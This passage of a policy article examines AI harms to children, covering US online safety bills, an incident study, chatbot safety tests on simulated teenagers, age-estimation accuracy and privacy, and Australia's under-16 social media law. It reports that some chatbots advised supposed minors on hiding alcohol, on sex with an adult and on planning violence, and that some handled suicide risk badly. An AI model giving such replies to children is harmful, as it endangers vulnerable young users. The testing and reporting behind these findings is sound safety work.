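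A duty of care lets a court ask whether a company designed its product carefully enough, whereas a company can answer a rule about policies by producing its policies. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at the Catholic University of America, warned that the House bill would shield companies already facing lawsuits over harm to children. California's legislators made a similar concession when they dropped SB 1119's ban on unreasonable risk days before the final vote.

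Senators Marsha Blackburn (R-Tenn.), Maria Cantwell (D-Wash.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) opposed the House version. Critics of the duty of care say it would violate the First Amendment. Free-speech groups also objected to the House bill, which omits that duty, and Roll Call quotes Joe Mullin of EFF raising the same concern about age checks that he raised about the CHATBOT Act.

Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who negotiated the compromise, defended it as "a floor, not the ceiling". States could still pass and enforce stricter laws, including ones that impose a duty of care, so California's chatbot rules should survive. House negotiators also tightened the text shortly before the vote, for example by removing a requirement that platforms' policies consider technical feasibility.

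The package is still in the Senate. In November senators were considering using the annual defence bill to pass online safety measures. If they fail, the House bill lapses in January with the others.

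## Where the documented harms to children arose

A duty of care over product design rests on the assumption that harm arises from the product. Supporters of duties on model developers can answer that the model writes every reply a child reads. Records of actual harm should help settle the question. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, published in October 2026, is the first large study of such records to cover only minors.

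### 1,331 reported incidents

The researchers collected incidents from three public databases: 1,143 from the OECD's AI incident monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They included an event if credible reporting had made it public, AI had played a material part, and a minor had suffered harm or plausibly could have. They recorded one main failure for each incident, the one closest to the harm.

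| Main failure | Incidents | Share | Most common type | Who can act, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and organisation | 779 | 59% | Breaking the norms of the setting, such as what is suitable for children (398) | The company or institution using the system, and those who regulate it |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) | Platforms, through controls on users |
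| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) | Model developers |
| Privacy | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private data (nearly all) | Developers and deployers together |

On these figures, 85 percent of the incidents had a main failure outside the model, partly because the coding rule let researchers record only the closest failure. If a chatbot tells a 13-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol, the model wrote the advice and the deployer put it in front of the child, so researchers will tend to record the deployer's failure. The model may therefore have contributed to many more than 196 incidents.

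The incidents were also difficult to classify. Two researchers independently coded a random sample of 150, and their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By convention, 0.8 supports firm conclusions and 0.67 is the lowest score that supports tentative ones. The researchers disagreed most over neighbouring types, such as a company breaking the norms of a setting and a company failing to follow regulations. Both belong to the deployment group, so that group's total of 779 may be more reliable than the figures for the types within it.

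Journalists largely determine what enters the databases. Fake nude images at a school make the news, but a girl who gradually stops seeing her friends because she prefers a chatbot usually does not. Sexualised images and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total, but the researchers warn against concluding that these harms outweigh dependence. One scandal can also produce several entries. OECD's *Spain Fines Minors for AI-Generated Sexual Images of Adolescents* (2025), for example, concerns a fine for images that schoolboys made two years earlier.

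The collection extends well beyond chatbots. It includes a school weapons detector that mistook a bag of chips for a gun and a robotaxi that failed to stop for a school bus, so the totals may not hold for companion apps. The researchers counted which harms and failures appeared together and made no claims about causes. Individual cases are more useful for working out who could have intervened.

### Fake nude images in Almendralejo

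In August or September 2023, boys in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, copied photographs from local girls' social media profiles and used AI tools to combine the girls' faces with naked bodies. According to *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* (Sánchez Benítez, 2025), which analyses the judgment, there were twenty victims aged 11 to 15, and the court held fifteen boys responsible. The boys found the tools, including ClothOff, through links on the messaging app Telegram and shared the images in two WhatsApp groups.

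The girls had not used the tools, so no parental control on their own phones could have prevented the images. An app store check would probably have missed the boys, because they reached the tools through links. An age check by the company running ClothOff might have stopped these boys, but an adult could still have made the same pictures.

ClothOff needed a safeguard that refused requests to undress identifiable people, but its operator had little reason to add one because undressing people was the tool's purpose. The developer of the underlying image model could have trained it to refuse such requests or filtered its training data, but the incident study does not record who developed the model.

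The researchers coded the case as malicious use but concluded that the decisive control was over what the image system would produce. The tool remained available after its users were punished. In June 2024 a juvenile court found the boys responsible for degrading treatment and for distributing child pornography, and ordered a year of supervision that included sex education. Spain's data protection agency later fined one of them €2,000, reduced to €1,200. The Irish Times' *Spain issues fine for AI generated sexual images in landmark sanction* (2025) describes this as the country's first such case. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Nudes of 18 Minors Spark Investigation in Almería* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Spanish authorities were investigating the use of ClothOff to make sexual images of at least 18 schoolgirls in another city.

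### Snapchat's My AI

Snap added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app, Snapchat, in 2023. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), filed in the state's lawsuit against Snap, alleges that My AI relies on OpenAI's ChatGPT technology and that Snap offered it to users of all ages. The complaint cites tests on underage accounts in which My AI advised a supposed 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana, and told a supposed 13-year-old how to set the mood for sex with a 31-year-old partner.

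Snap already had an age on record for these accounts, so an age signal from the phone would have added nothing. Snap could have told the model to treat the users as children, filtered the replies or kept the chatbot out of teenagers' accounts. OpenAI could have trained its model to refuse such requests from minors, but the model would have needed to learn the user's age from Snap or from the conversation. Snap was therefore best placed to prevent these replies, and the incident researchers also treated the case as a deployment failure.

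The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took a similar view. Its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) announced that it had referred a complaint about Snap's "deployment" of My AI to the Justice Department. The Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025) reported that the complaint was not public and that two commissioners opposed the referral. Snap replied that the commission "lacks concrete evidence", according to Reuters' *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025). Utah's examples come from testers, so they are evidence of what My AI would tell a child but not that a particular child was harmed.

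### A relationship built over months

The incident researchers used the death of Sewell Setzer, whose mother sued Character.AI, as their example of harm that builds up slowly. They attributed it mainly to over-reliance or to a design that misleads users about how human a chatbot is, a failure they recorded in 146 incidents. They argue that months of conversation can end in harm even if no single reply breaks a rule, so a filter that checks one message at a time can miss the danger. The deployer is best placed to notice it because it holds the whole conversation history.

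In tests, many of the companion apps' replies were harmful on their own, and better models or filters could have stopped some of them.

### Researchers posing as minors

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. One investigator played a teenager in three emergencies: suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot was in each. They judged 83 percent of the general assistants' responses appropriate and 22 percent of the companions'. The general assistants referred the teenager to specific help in 73 percent of conversations and the companions in 11 percent.

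Companion apps may do worse because their makers design them to stay in character, or because they run on weaker models. The test cannot separate these explanations.

Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, examined what happens when a chatbot has good reason to think a user is under 13. From December 2025 to January 2026, they ran 1,050 automated experiments on the websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. Some messages gave an age or school grade, with spelling to match, such as "i am in kindrgartin". Others only hinted at the user's age, for example by asking for help with simple sums.

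When the messages stated the user's age directly, the chatbots estimated it correctly 93 to 99 percent of the time. None blocked a child, although the companies' policies barred under-13s except on Google's supervised accounts. Some chatbots used emojis and slang even when their replies stated that the user was not a child.

This is strong evidence that deployers failed, since the model could recognise the child but the product did nothing. However, the experiments averaged fewer than five exchanges each, so they would have missed any account reviews that companies do later.

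### The same model in different products

Tests have found that the same model can fail more or less often depending on how a deployer sets it up. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models through 32,555 simulated conversations in which another model played teenagers aged 13 to 17, using scenarios written by clinicians. They tested each model with no added instructions and again with instructions based on OpenAI's principles for under-18s. The added instructions identified the user as a teenager, told the model to put safety first and ruled out romantic roleplay. A third model scored the replies.

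| What the researchers tested | Failure rate without instructions | Failure rate with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 safety criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The instructions cut the overall failure rate by more than 40% without changing the models. A deployer could add similar text to its own product with little effort, but only if it knows a user is a teenager or treats everyone as one. Many replies on emotional dependence improved only from failing to partly adequate.

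The instructions did not help the models respond to hints of suicide risk. Some models write out their reasoning before replying, and there they often mentioned a warning sign without treating it as a danger. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, found that newer models handle direct statements such as "I want to end it" much better than older ones, but teenagers often speak less directly. Improving responses to hints probably requires better training, or a separate classifier that either the model developer or the deployer could add.

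The choice of model mattered too. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0 percent of the time without instructions, while Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 43.6 percent of the time with them. A deployer using Gemini 3.6 Flash with instructions would therefore see about three times the failure rate of one using GPT-6.1 Sol without them.

Mock and colleagues tested models through their APIs, whereas *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the products the public uses. The study simulated 960 conversations about suicide with six invented users, two of them teenagers. On Character.AI, it used one model with three characters: a best friend, a bully and a therapist. At least five instances of harmful behaviour occurred in 85.0 percent of conversations with the friend, 86.7 percent with the bully and 92.5 percent with the therapist.

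The character made little difference, but the three characters also shared the rest of Character.AI's app, so the problem could lie in the model or the product. Liao and colleagues acknowledge their data cannot identify the cause. The type of product does not explain everything either. Grok 4.3, a general assistant, reached 82.5 percent, above the companion app Replika at 76.7 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate at 10.0 percent.

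In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, described in Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys on ten chatbots. My AI refused to help plan violence more than half the time, according to ASIS International, while ChatGPT was among the eight that helped in more than half of their responses. Yet Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* calls My AI "just a ChatGPT wrapper".

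In that test, Snap's My AI was safer than OpenAI's ChatGPT. Snap may have added stricter instructions or filters, or My AI may have used a different OpenAI model from ChatGPT. The test was also small, with 720 replies across all ten chatbots.

### What incident reports would need to record

Researchers could separate the model's part in these harms from the product's by running the same scripted conversations through several models in one app, and through several apps that use one model. Outsiders cannot swap the model inside someone else's product, so they would need the companies' help, though a regulator or independent auditor with access could run the test.

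The study of the 1,331 cases recommends mandatory reports of real incidents that give the child's age band, the setting, the type of provider, and whether the child used the system or only appeared in its output. It suggests adding these fields to existing schemes, such as the EU AI Act's reporting of serious incidents involving high-risk systems.

To be useful for deciding where safeguards should sit, the reports would also have to include the model and its version, the deployer, and how the child reached the product, such as through an app, a browser or a toy. They should also include the age the deployer had on record and how the deployer got it. Investigators could then see whether one model caused similar harm in several products, and how many of the children came through a browser, where app store checks do not apply. California's attorney general could ask for these details in the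 public complaints channel that SB 1119 requires.

Companies would also have to disclose how many minors use each product. ChatGPT will probably appear in more reports than a small companion app because more children use it, so the number of reports alone is not enough to tell which product is more dangerous.

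## How accurately age can be established, and what it costs in privacy

An incident report can record the age a company had on file for a child, but that age may be wrong. California's age signal relies on a typed birth date, which is easy to fake, so companies also estimate age from faces, voices and behaviour, or ask for documents.

How accurate an age check must be depends on what it controls. An adult wrongly denied romantic roleplay loses less than one wrongly denied an account. A 17-year-old who passes for 18 on a homework helper is in less danger than a 12-year-old who does so on an erotic companion app.

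### Estimating age from a face

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing public test of software that estimates age from photographs. Any developer can submit an algorithm, which NIST runs on pictures of people whose ages it knows. In a 2014 NIST study of 6 million images, the best algorithm was off by 4.3 years on average. By October 2024, the best average error for 13- to 16-year-olds was 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*.

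How often the software puts someone on the wrong side of a legal age matters more than its average error. NIST (2026) calls it a false positive when the software judges an underage person to be old enough, and a false negative when it wrongly judges someone to be too young.

A company can reduce false positives, in which someone underage is judged old enough, by setting the age threshold well above the legal age, as a shop does when it asks anyone who looks under 25 for identification. NIST calls this Challenge 25. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) measures these false positives by counting how many 14- to 17-year-olds the software judges to be over 25.

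The best algorithm in the May 2026 results, from Dermalog, let through 1.7 percent, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. An algorithm from Entrust wrongly judged 6.0 percent of women and 12.8 percent of men too young, among the lowest rates NIST had recorded. These figures come from different products, but a deployer needs both error rates to be low in the one it buys.

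The test pictures are visa photos, police mugshots, immigration photos and webcam images from border crossings. Phone selfies taken in a dark bedroom may be harder to judge. The border images are probably the closest match to such selfies, since many have poor lighting or a turned head. The tests do not cover children who hold up a photo of someone older.

No age estimation product is best at everything. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports that rankings shift with the age threshold, demographic group and image resolution. In 2025, Yoti had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16, while Idemia had the lowest Challenge 25 false positive rate on two sets of photos, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. A law requiring companies to buy a top-ranked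 algorithm would therefore have to specify which ranking.

### Why mistakes cluster near the legal age

A small error changes the outcome only for someone close to the threshold. The software would have to overestimate a 17-year-old's age by one year to pass them as 18, and a 12-year-old's by six.

If the estimates for people of each age form a bell curve centred on their true age, with an average error of about two years (a standard deviation of 2.5 years), the results are as follows.

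| True age | Judged 18 or over | Judged 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.8% | Almost none |
| 14 | 5.5% | Almost none |
| 16 | 21% | Almost none |
| 17 | 34% | 0.1% |
| 18 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 79% | 2% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 50% |
| 30 | Almost all | 98% |

With the threshold at 18, a third of 17-year-olds pass and half of 18-year-olds fail. Raising it to 25 stops nearly all minors, but 98 percent of 20-year-olds then have to prove their age another way.

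NIST's best algorithm let through 17 in every 1,000 people aged 14 to 17. The curve implies a much lower rate, with about one 17-year-old in 1,000 passing for 25, and even fewer younger teenagers. The difference probably arises because some teenagers look much older than they are.

Setting a face-estimation threshold well above the minimum age is practical only if the people it stops can prove their age with a document. Most 20-year-olds can, but many 14-year-olds cannot, so face estimation is better suited to keeping minors out of adult products than to enforcing a minimum age of 13 or 16.

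Facial age estimation is also poorly suited to the age ranges in the Texas and California laws, which separate 13- to 15-year-olds from 16- and 17-year-olds. Even with a wider band of 13 to 16, Yoti's algorithm correctly placed only 57 percent of people that age in October 2024, and it wrongly placed about one in twelve 8- to 12-year-olds in the band. A company that needs to know whether a user is 15 or 16 will have to rely on a parent or a document.

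### Estimating age from a voice

Young children often talk to AI products instead of typing, and a toy may have no camera. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* tested general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia on recordings of 278 American children aged 5 to 11. It asked whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was, asking each question three times.

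Depending on the type of recording, the models placed a child over 13 in 2.5 to 42.5 percent of their answers. Only 3 of the 12 combinations of model and recording type met the researchers' limit of 5 percent. On one set of clips, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by an average of 1.5 years. Guessing that every child was seven would have been more accurate, with an average error of 1.1 years. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

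An age check with a low error rate can still let many children through if they can keep trying. In a test with background noise, Gemini wrongly judged the speaker to be over 13 in 6.1 percent of its answers. Over 27 queries per child, 67.9 percent of the children passed as over 13 at least once.

Results also depend on how a product handles a model's refusals to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview was wrong in 42.5 percent of the answers it gave about one set of short clips, but it often declined to answer. A product using it would wrongly admit 14.7 percent if it treated every refusal as a sign of a child, and 80.1 percent if it treated refusals as adults. The deployer makes that choice, so the model's accuracy alone does not show how many children a product will miss.

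A software fault can distort age estimates more than a weak model does. An error in a code library garbled recordings on their way to Gemini, which then estimated an average age of 36.8 for children whose average age was 7.4, and no warning appeared. A model developer's own accuracy tests would not catch this fault, because it lay in the software connecting a product to the model.

A partial remedy was to count a speaker as over 13 only when the model's yes-or-no answer and its age estimate agreed, which cut the error rate below 3 percent in ten of the twelve combinations. But all the speakers were under 13, so a system that judged everyone to be a child would have scored perfectly, and the study cannot show how many teenagers or adults this method would mistake for young children.

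Age estimates based on text alone were less accurate. From transcripts, the Google and OpenAI models each classified more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds as over 13. A chatbot that sees only text may therefore struggle to estimate a child's age unless the child states an age or mentions a school grade, which the chatbots tested by Figueira and colleagues nearly always interpreted correctly.

### How OpenAI predicts age

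OpenAI predicts a user's age from more than a single message. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026), its model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and how use changes over time. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user discusses. OpenAI has not published how much weight each signal carries.

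If OpenAI predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT turns on its teenage protections and keeps the account open. This can happen even if the user gave an adult birth date, and because OpenAI updates its predictions, it can also happen after someone has used the adult version for some time. The user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

Adults can appeal through Persona, an outside verification company, though not from every account. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. If it confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the protections and stops predicting that account's age. The help page does not give the age a face must appear to be for a selfie to pass, although a threshold of 18 would let through far more 17-year-olds than a threshold of 25.

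OpenAI's policy is to apply the safer settings when it is unsure of a user's age, but in practice it seems to accept a typed adult birth date at first. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a test with several new accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent to drive them.

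Some messages said the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but no account was switched to the teenage version and no request to verify age appeared. A parent who saw such a reply might reasonably assume that the protections were on.

Seven days may be too short for a system that uses patterns over time, and adult testers working through a list do not behave exactly like a 13-year-old. The test cannot show how many real teenagers OpenAI misses, but it shows that a child's own statement was not enough to change the account. OpenAI could fix that without making its predictions more accurate.

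OpenAI has not published error rates for the system. The Decoder, an AI news site, relays a Wall Street Journal report that it misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18. If that rate applied to all those users, about 12 million minors would be using the adult version. The figure became public during a dispute over OpenAI's plan to allow erotic content for adults, and OpenAI then postponed the plan. The system may have improved since.

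ChatGPT sometimes mistakes adults for teenagers, but the rate is unknown. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults placed in the teenage version, some of whom thought that proving their age would invade their privacy.

### What the error rates mean for 100 million users

Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, and its age prediction misses 10 percent of minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of adults as minors. It would correctly flag 9 million minors and leave 1 million unprotected. It would also restrict 4.5 million adults, a third of the 13.5 million people flagged.

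The company can move the cutoff, but reducing one type of error increases the other. The rates below are invented to illustrate the size of the trade-off.

| Setting | Minors missed | Adults misjudged | Unprotected minors | Restricted adults | Adults among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 12% | 0.5 million | 10.8 million | 53% |
| Middle | 10% | 5% | 1 million | 4.5 million | 33% |
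| Lenient | 20% | 2% | 2 million | 1.8 million | 18% |

Going from the middle setting to the strict one protects another 500,000 minors and restricts another 6.3 million adults. That may be acceptable if the adults lose only gore and romantic roleplay and can restore access by taking a selfie, but it would be much harder to defend if they lost the whole service.

The smaller the share of minors among users, the larger the share of flagged users who are adults. If only 1 million of the 100 million users were minors, the middle setting would flag 900,000 minors and 4.95 million adults, so about 85 percent of the people flagged would be adults. Age prediction therefore works better for a chatbot popular with teenagers than for a tax program.

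If half of the 4.5 million misjudged adults appealed by verifying their age, 2.25 million people would have to send a selfie or an identity document to an outside company. Some minors would appeal too. If 900,000 of the 9 million flagged minors submitted a selfie and the software performed as well as NIST's best Challenge 25 result, about 15,000 would pass. The system missed far more minors at the start, about a million, so improving the prediction would achieve more than making appeals stricter.

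### Who ends up with the data

Lueks and colleagues distinguish between online age checks and offline ones, which are done on a device or through a stored credential. The choice determines who sees the face or document used to check a person's age.

| Who makes the check | What that party receives | What the app learns | Main privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app's own company | A selfie, a document or an analysis of the user's behaviour | Everything | The company can link a legal identity to private conversations |
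| An outside vendor | A selfie or document | The result, sometimes with a birth date | One vendor handles documents for many services |
| The app store | A payment card or document | An age range | Adults who never use a risky app are checked too |
| The device | An age typed at setup, or a document or face scan | An age range | The operating system provider knows the age, and many apps may receive it |

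A vendor keeps the document away from the chatbot company, but how well it separates the two depends on the terms between them. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI never receives it. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction, although it only needs to know whether the user is over 18.

Deleting files limits how much a thief could take. If the 2.25 million adults in the example verified their ages evenly over a year, a vendor that deleted files after seven days would hold about 43,000 people's files at a time, while one that kept them would hold all 2.25 million by the end of the year. Users cannot check that a vendor has deleted their files, so a regulator or auditor would have to.

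Estimating age from behaviour spares most people from submitting documents, but the company has to analyse what they discuss and when. ChatGPT users can stop this analysis by verifying their age with Persona, where that option is available, but they then have to submit a selfie or document. They can also write to OpenAI to object.

A chatbot company already holds its users' conversations, so it needs less new data to predict their ages than an app store or operating system provider, which would have to start monitoring what people do inside apps. That is a good reason for only deployers to predict age from behaviour, and for devices to use only an age supplied by a parent or adult user.

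European rules push companies to collect less personal data. According to Lueks and colleagues, the European Commission's guidelines for online platforms assess an age check by how accurate and reliable it is, how hard it is to evade, how far it intrudes on users' rights and whether it disadvantages any group. If several methods work about equally well, a platform has to choose the least intrusive. Data protection law also favours age tokens that do not name the user and estimates made on the user's device over central databases of identity documents.

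Under the same law, a service that relies on consent to process a child's data needs a parent's consent if the child is below a certain age, which ranges from 13 to 16 by country. An age-check company may therefore need to know a child's age before it can lawfully check that age.

### Proving an age without revealing it

A phone could use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that its owner is over 18 without sharing an identity document. A website that relied on these proofs would have no passport scans for a thief to steal.

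Someone still has to check a user's age before their phone can prove it. If that check requires a passport, people without one are excluded, however private the later proofs are.

A proof of age, like an age signal, fails when a 14-year-old borrows a parent's unlocked phone. German rules for hardcore pornography deal with this by requiring reliable identification first and then secure authentication at each visit. A similar rule for companion chatbots would stop more children, but adults would have to confirm their identity every time they opened the app.

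Cryptography would therefore improve privacy but would not reduce the number of wrong ages. It would make a strict check at the device or store easier to accept, because apps would receive very little information.

### What would settle the question

*Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 publications on children and age checks. Of these, 52 dealt with rights and access and 46 with privacy, but only 25 with accuracy, error and fairness. The publications rarely identified who was responsible when a check wrongly excluded a child, or how the child could challenge the result.

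They also found that the term "age verification" covered very different processes. A government document and a typed birth date can both produce the result "over 18", and a deployer that receives only the result cannot tell which was used. Age signals should therefore include how the age was established, as Apple's already can.

Child-safety experts interviewed by Bonifacic, including those who welcomed ChatGPT for Teens, agreed that it needs extensive independent testing. The most useful test would recruit volunteers whose ages the researchers had confirmed, with parents' consent for minors, and compare several ways of establishing age on the same people. Researchers would record the age on each volunteer's phone, the estimate from a selfie, and the age prediction from a chatbot account after a week and after three months.

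The researchers should publish error rates for each year of age from 10 to 25, because an average over all users would hide the mistakes near 13 and 18. They should also report results by sex and ethnic background, count refusals and retries, and track the outcomes of appeals. Companies would have to cooperate, since outsiders cannot see most of their predictions. A regulator could make that cooperation a condition of relying on the method.

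The results would help lawmakers decide where the duty should sit. If the ages on phones proved correct for most younger children but wrong for many 16-year-olds, lawmakers could rely on the operating system for the younger group and require deployers to look for the teenagers it missed. If behavioural prediction also missed most of those teenagers, the case for SB 1119's other option, protecting every user as a child, would be stronger.

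## What social media age limits have achieved

Knowing a user's age protects a child only if a company acts on it and the child does not get access another way. Social media age limits are the best available test of this, because researchers in Australia surveyed children before and after a national limit began.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from creating or keeping accounts. The companies are responsible for working out who is under 16. App stores and device makers have separate duties under the industry codes.

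Each company decides whether the law covers it, but a court can make the final decision. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considered ten platforms to be covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Messaging services and online games are exempt. Parents cannot consent to an exception, and neither they nor their children face any penalty. The law does not prescribe a method of checking age, but the regulator told platforms that asking users to type in their age was not enough on its own.

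The law restricts accounts and leaves viewing alone. A 13-year-old who watches YouTube without logging in breaks no rule, and neither does YouTube.

### Accounts removed, and the regulator's findings

In Australia, platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) gives Meta's own total for the first year as 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts.

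These totals count accounts, and one child can have several. Some accounts may have been dormant, and a child who loses one can open another. The totals therefore cannot show how many children stopped using social media.

In its first compliance findings, published in March 2026, the regulator identified serious failures at Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. According to EducationHQ, some platforms encouraged children to try an age check even after they had declared themselves underage. Some also let under-16s repeat the same check until they passed. Repeated attempts can defeat even a fairly accurate check, as the voice experiments on young children showed.

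In October, the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected legal action against all five platforms. The government had doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million and given the commissioner power to demand documents and question current or former employees (凤凰网, *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台*, 2026, relaying Bloomberg's interview with Wells). Days after Wells's statement, Meta faced a class action over alleged harm to Australian children (de Guzman, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children*, 2026).

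The regulator's investigation was still open in early December, a year after the law took effect. Wells responded to Meta's figures by saying, "We know there are still far too many kids on social media" (Smalley, 2026, *Under pressure from Australia*).

### What children did after the law began

The most detailed evidence comes from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again about three months later. eSafety enforces the law it was evaluating, but Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study and reviewed the report.

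| What the survey measured | November–December 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Child had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Child played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Child thought most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
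| Parent did not know that the child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth, but use fell much less. Of every 100 children surveyed, 13 had an account before the law but not afterwards. Ten of those 13 still used a restricted platform without an account of their own, and three had stopped. Another five had no account before the law but had one afterwards.

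The gap between accounts and use was widest on YouTube, where the share of children with an account fell from 33.2 to 23.3 percent but the share using the service fell only from 78.0 to 73.6 percent, which could be due to chance. Snapchat was the only platform where use fell by a statistically significant amount, from 31.5 to 27.9 percent. People can watch YouTube without logging in, whereas Snapchat is mainly for messaging friends and of little use without an account. Closing accounts therefore seems to reduce use more when a service depends on them.

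Some activity may have moved to other services. Children used messaging services and online games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent. The survey had no comparison group of children not covered by the law, and its two rounds took place at different times of the school year, so some of these changes may be seasonal. The children reported using social media as often as before, and about three in five still used it daily.

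The regulator also asked about sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing, and found no significant change. Before the law, 43.8 percent of children expected it to affect them badly and 19.3 percent expected it to help. Three months in, 19.9 percent reported a bad effect, 11.5 percent a good effect, and 65.4 percent no effect.

Few of these children left social media, so we can't conclude that leaving does nothing for wellbeing. But even a well-enforced limit may have only modest effects. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that reviews of the research have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health.

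### Comparing teenagers on either side of 16

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 436 adolescents before the law and 408 of them again about three months later. A before-and-after survey cannot separate the law's effect from everything else that changed, so the study used regression discontinuity, which compares teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. This comes closer to an experiment because the two groups are much alike, except that the law applies only to the younger one. If the law works, social media use should jump at the 16th birthday.

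Barnes and colleagues found no detectable jump in daily use or time spent. More than 85 percent of under-16s still used the restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Between 15 and 19 percent reported using a fake account, depending on age.

The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Its planned sample of 450 was large enough to detect daily use halving from 90 to 45 percent at the age limit, so it could easily have missed a fall of ten points. There is some sign of such a fall in the raw figures. Daily use dropped from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds while rising from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16.

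The method also measures the law's effect close to the legal age, where age estimates are least reliable. But daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds too, so errors in those estimates cannot be the whole explanation.

A smaller, later study supports the same conclusion. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes the study, published in *JAMA Pediatrics*, of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. By July 2026, seven months after the law began, 57 of them had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Only 60 had been asked to verify their age. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024.

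### Why friends matter

In March and April 2026, researchers surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 for a working paper summarised by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. They estimated that 27 percent of the 14- and 15-year-olds covered by the law were complying. Most of the others gave social reasons for staying on the platforms, such as having friends who were still there. Those who complied found it harder to keep up with friends and felt more bored.

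The researchers then asked teenagers what share of their peers would have to comply before they would do so themselves, and the average answer was about three-quarters. When actual compliance is far lower, some teenagers who comply find that too few of their friends have joined them and go back to social media, which gives others a reason to do the same. The researchers calculated that compliance would settle at around 18 percent unless enforcement changed.

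Teenagers also saw those who complied as less popular than those who did not, so the teenagers most able to set a trend were the ones who stayed. But the regulator's survey found that fewer children now believed most people their age used social media. If that number keeps falling, more teenagers may find that enough of their friends have left.

### Britain's age checks

Britain began by restricting content rather than accounts. Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required services with pornography to keep under-18s from normally encountering it. The regulator, Ofcom, expects "highly effective" checks, and Lueks and colleagues explain that ticking a box that says "I am over 18" does not qualify. Acceptable methods include credit cards, digital identity services, mobile network checks and facial age estimation.

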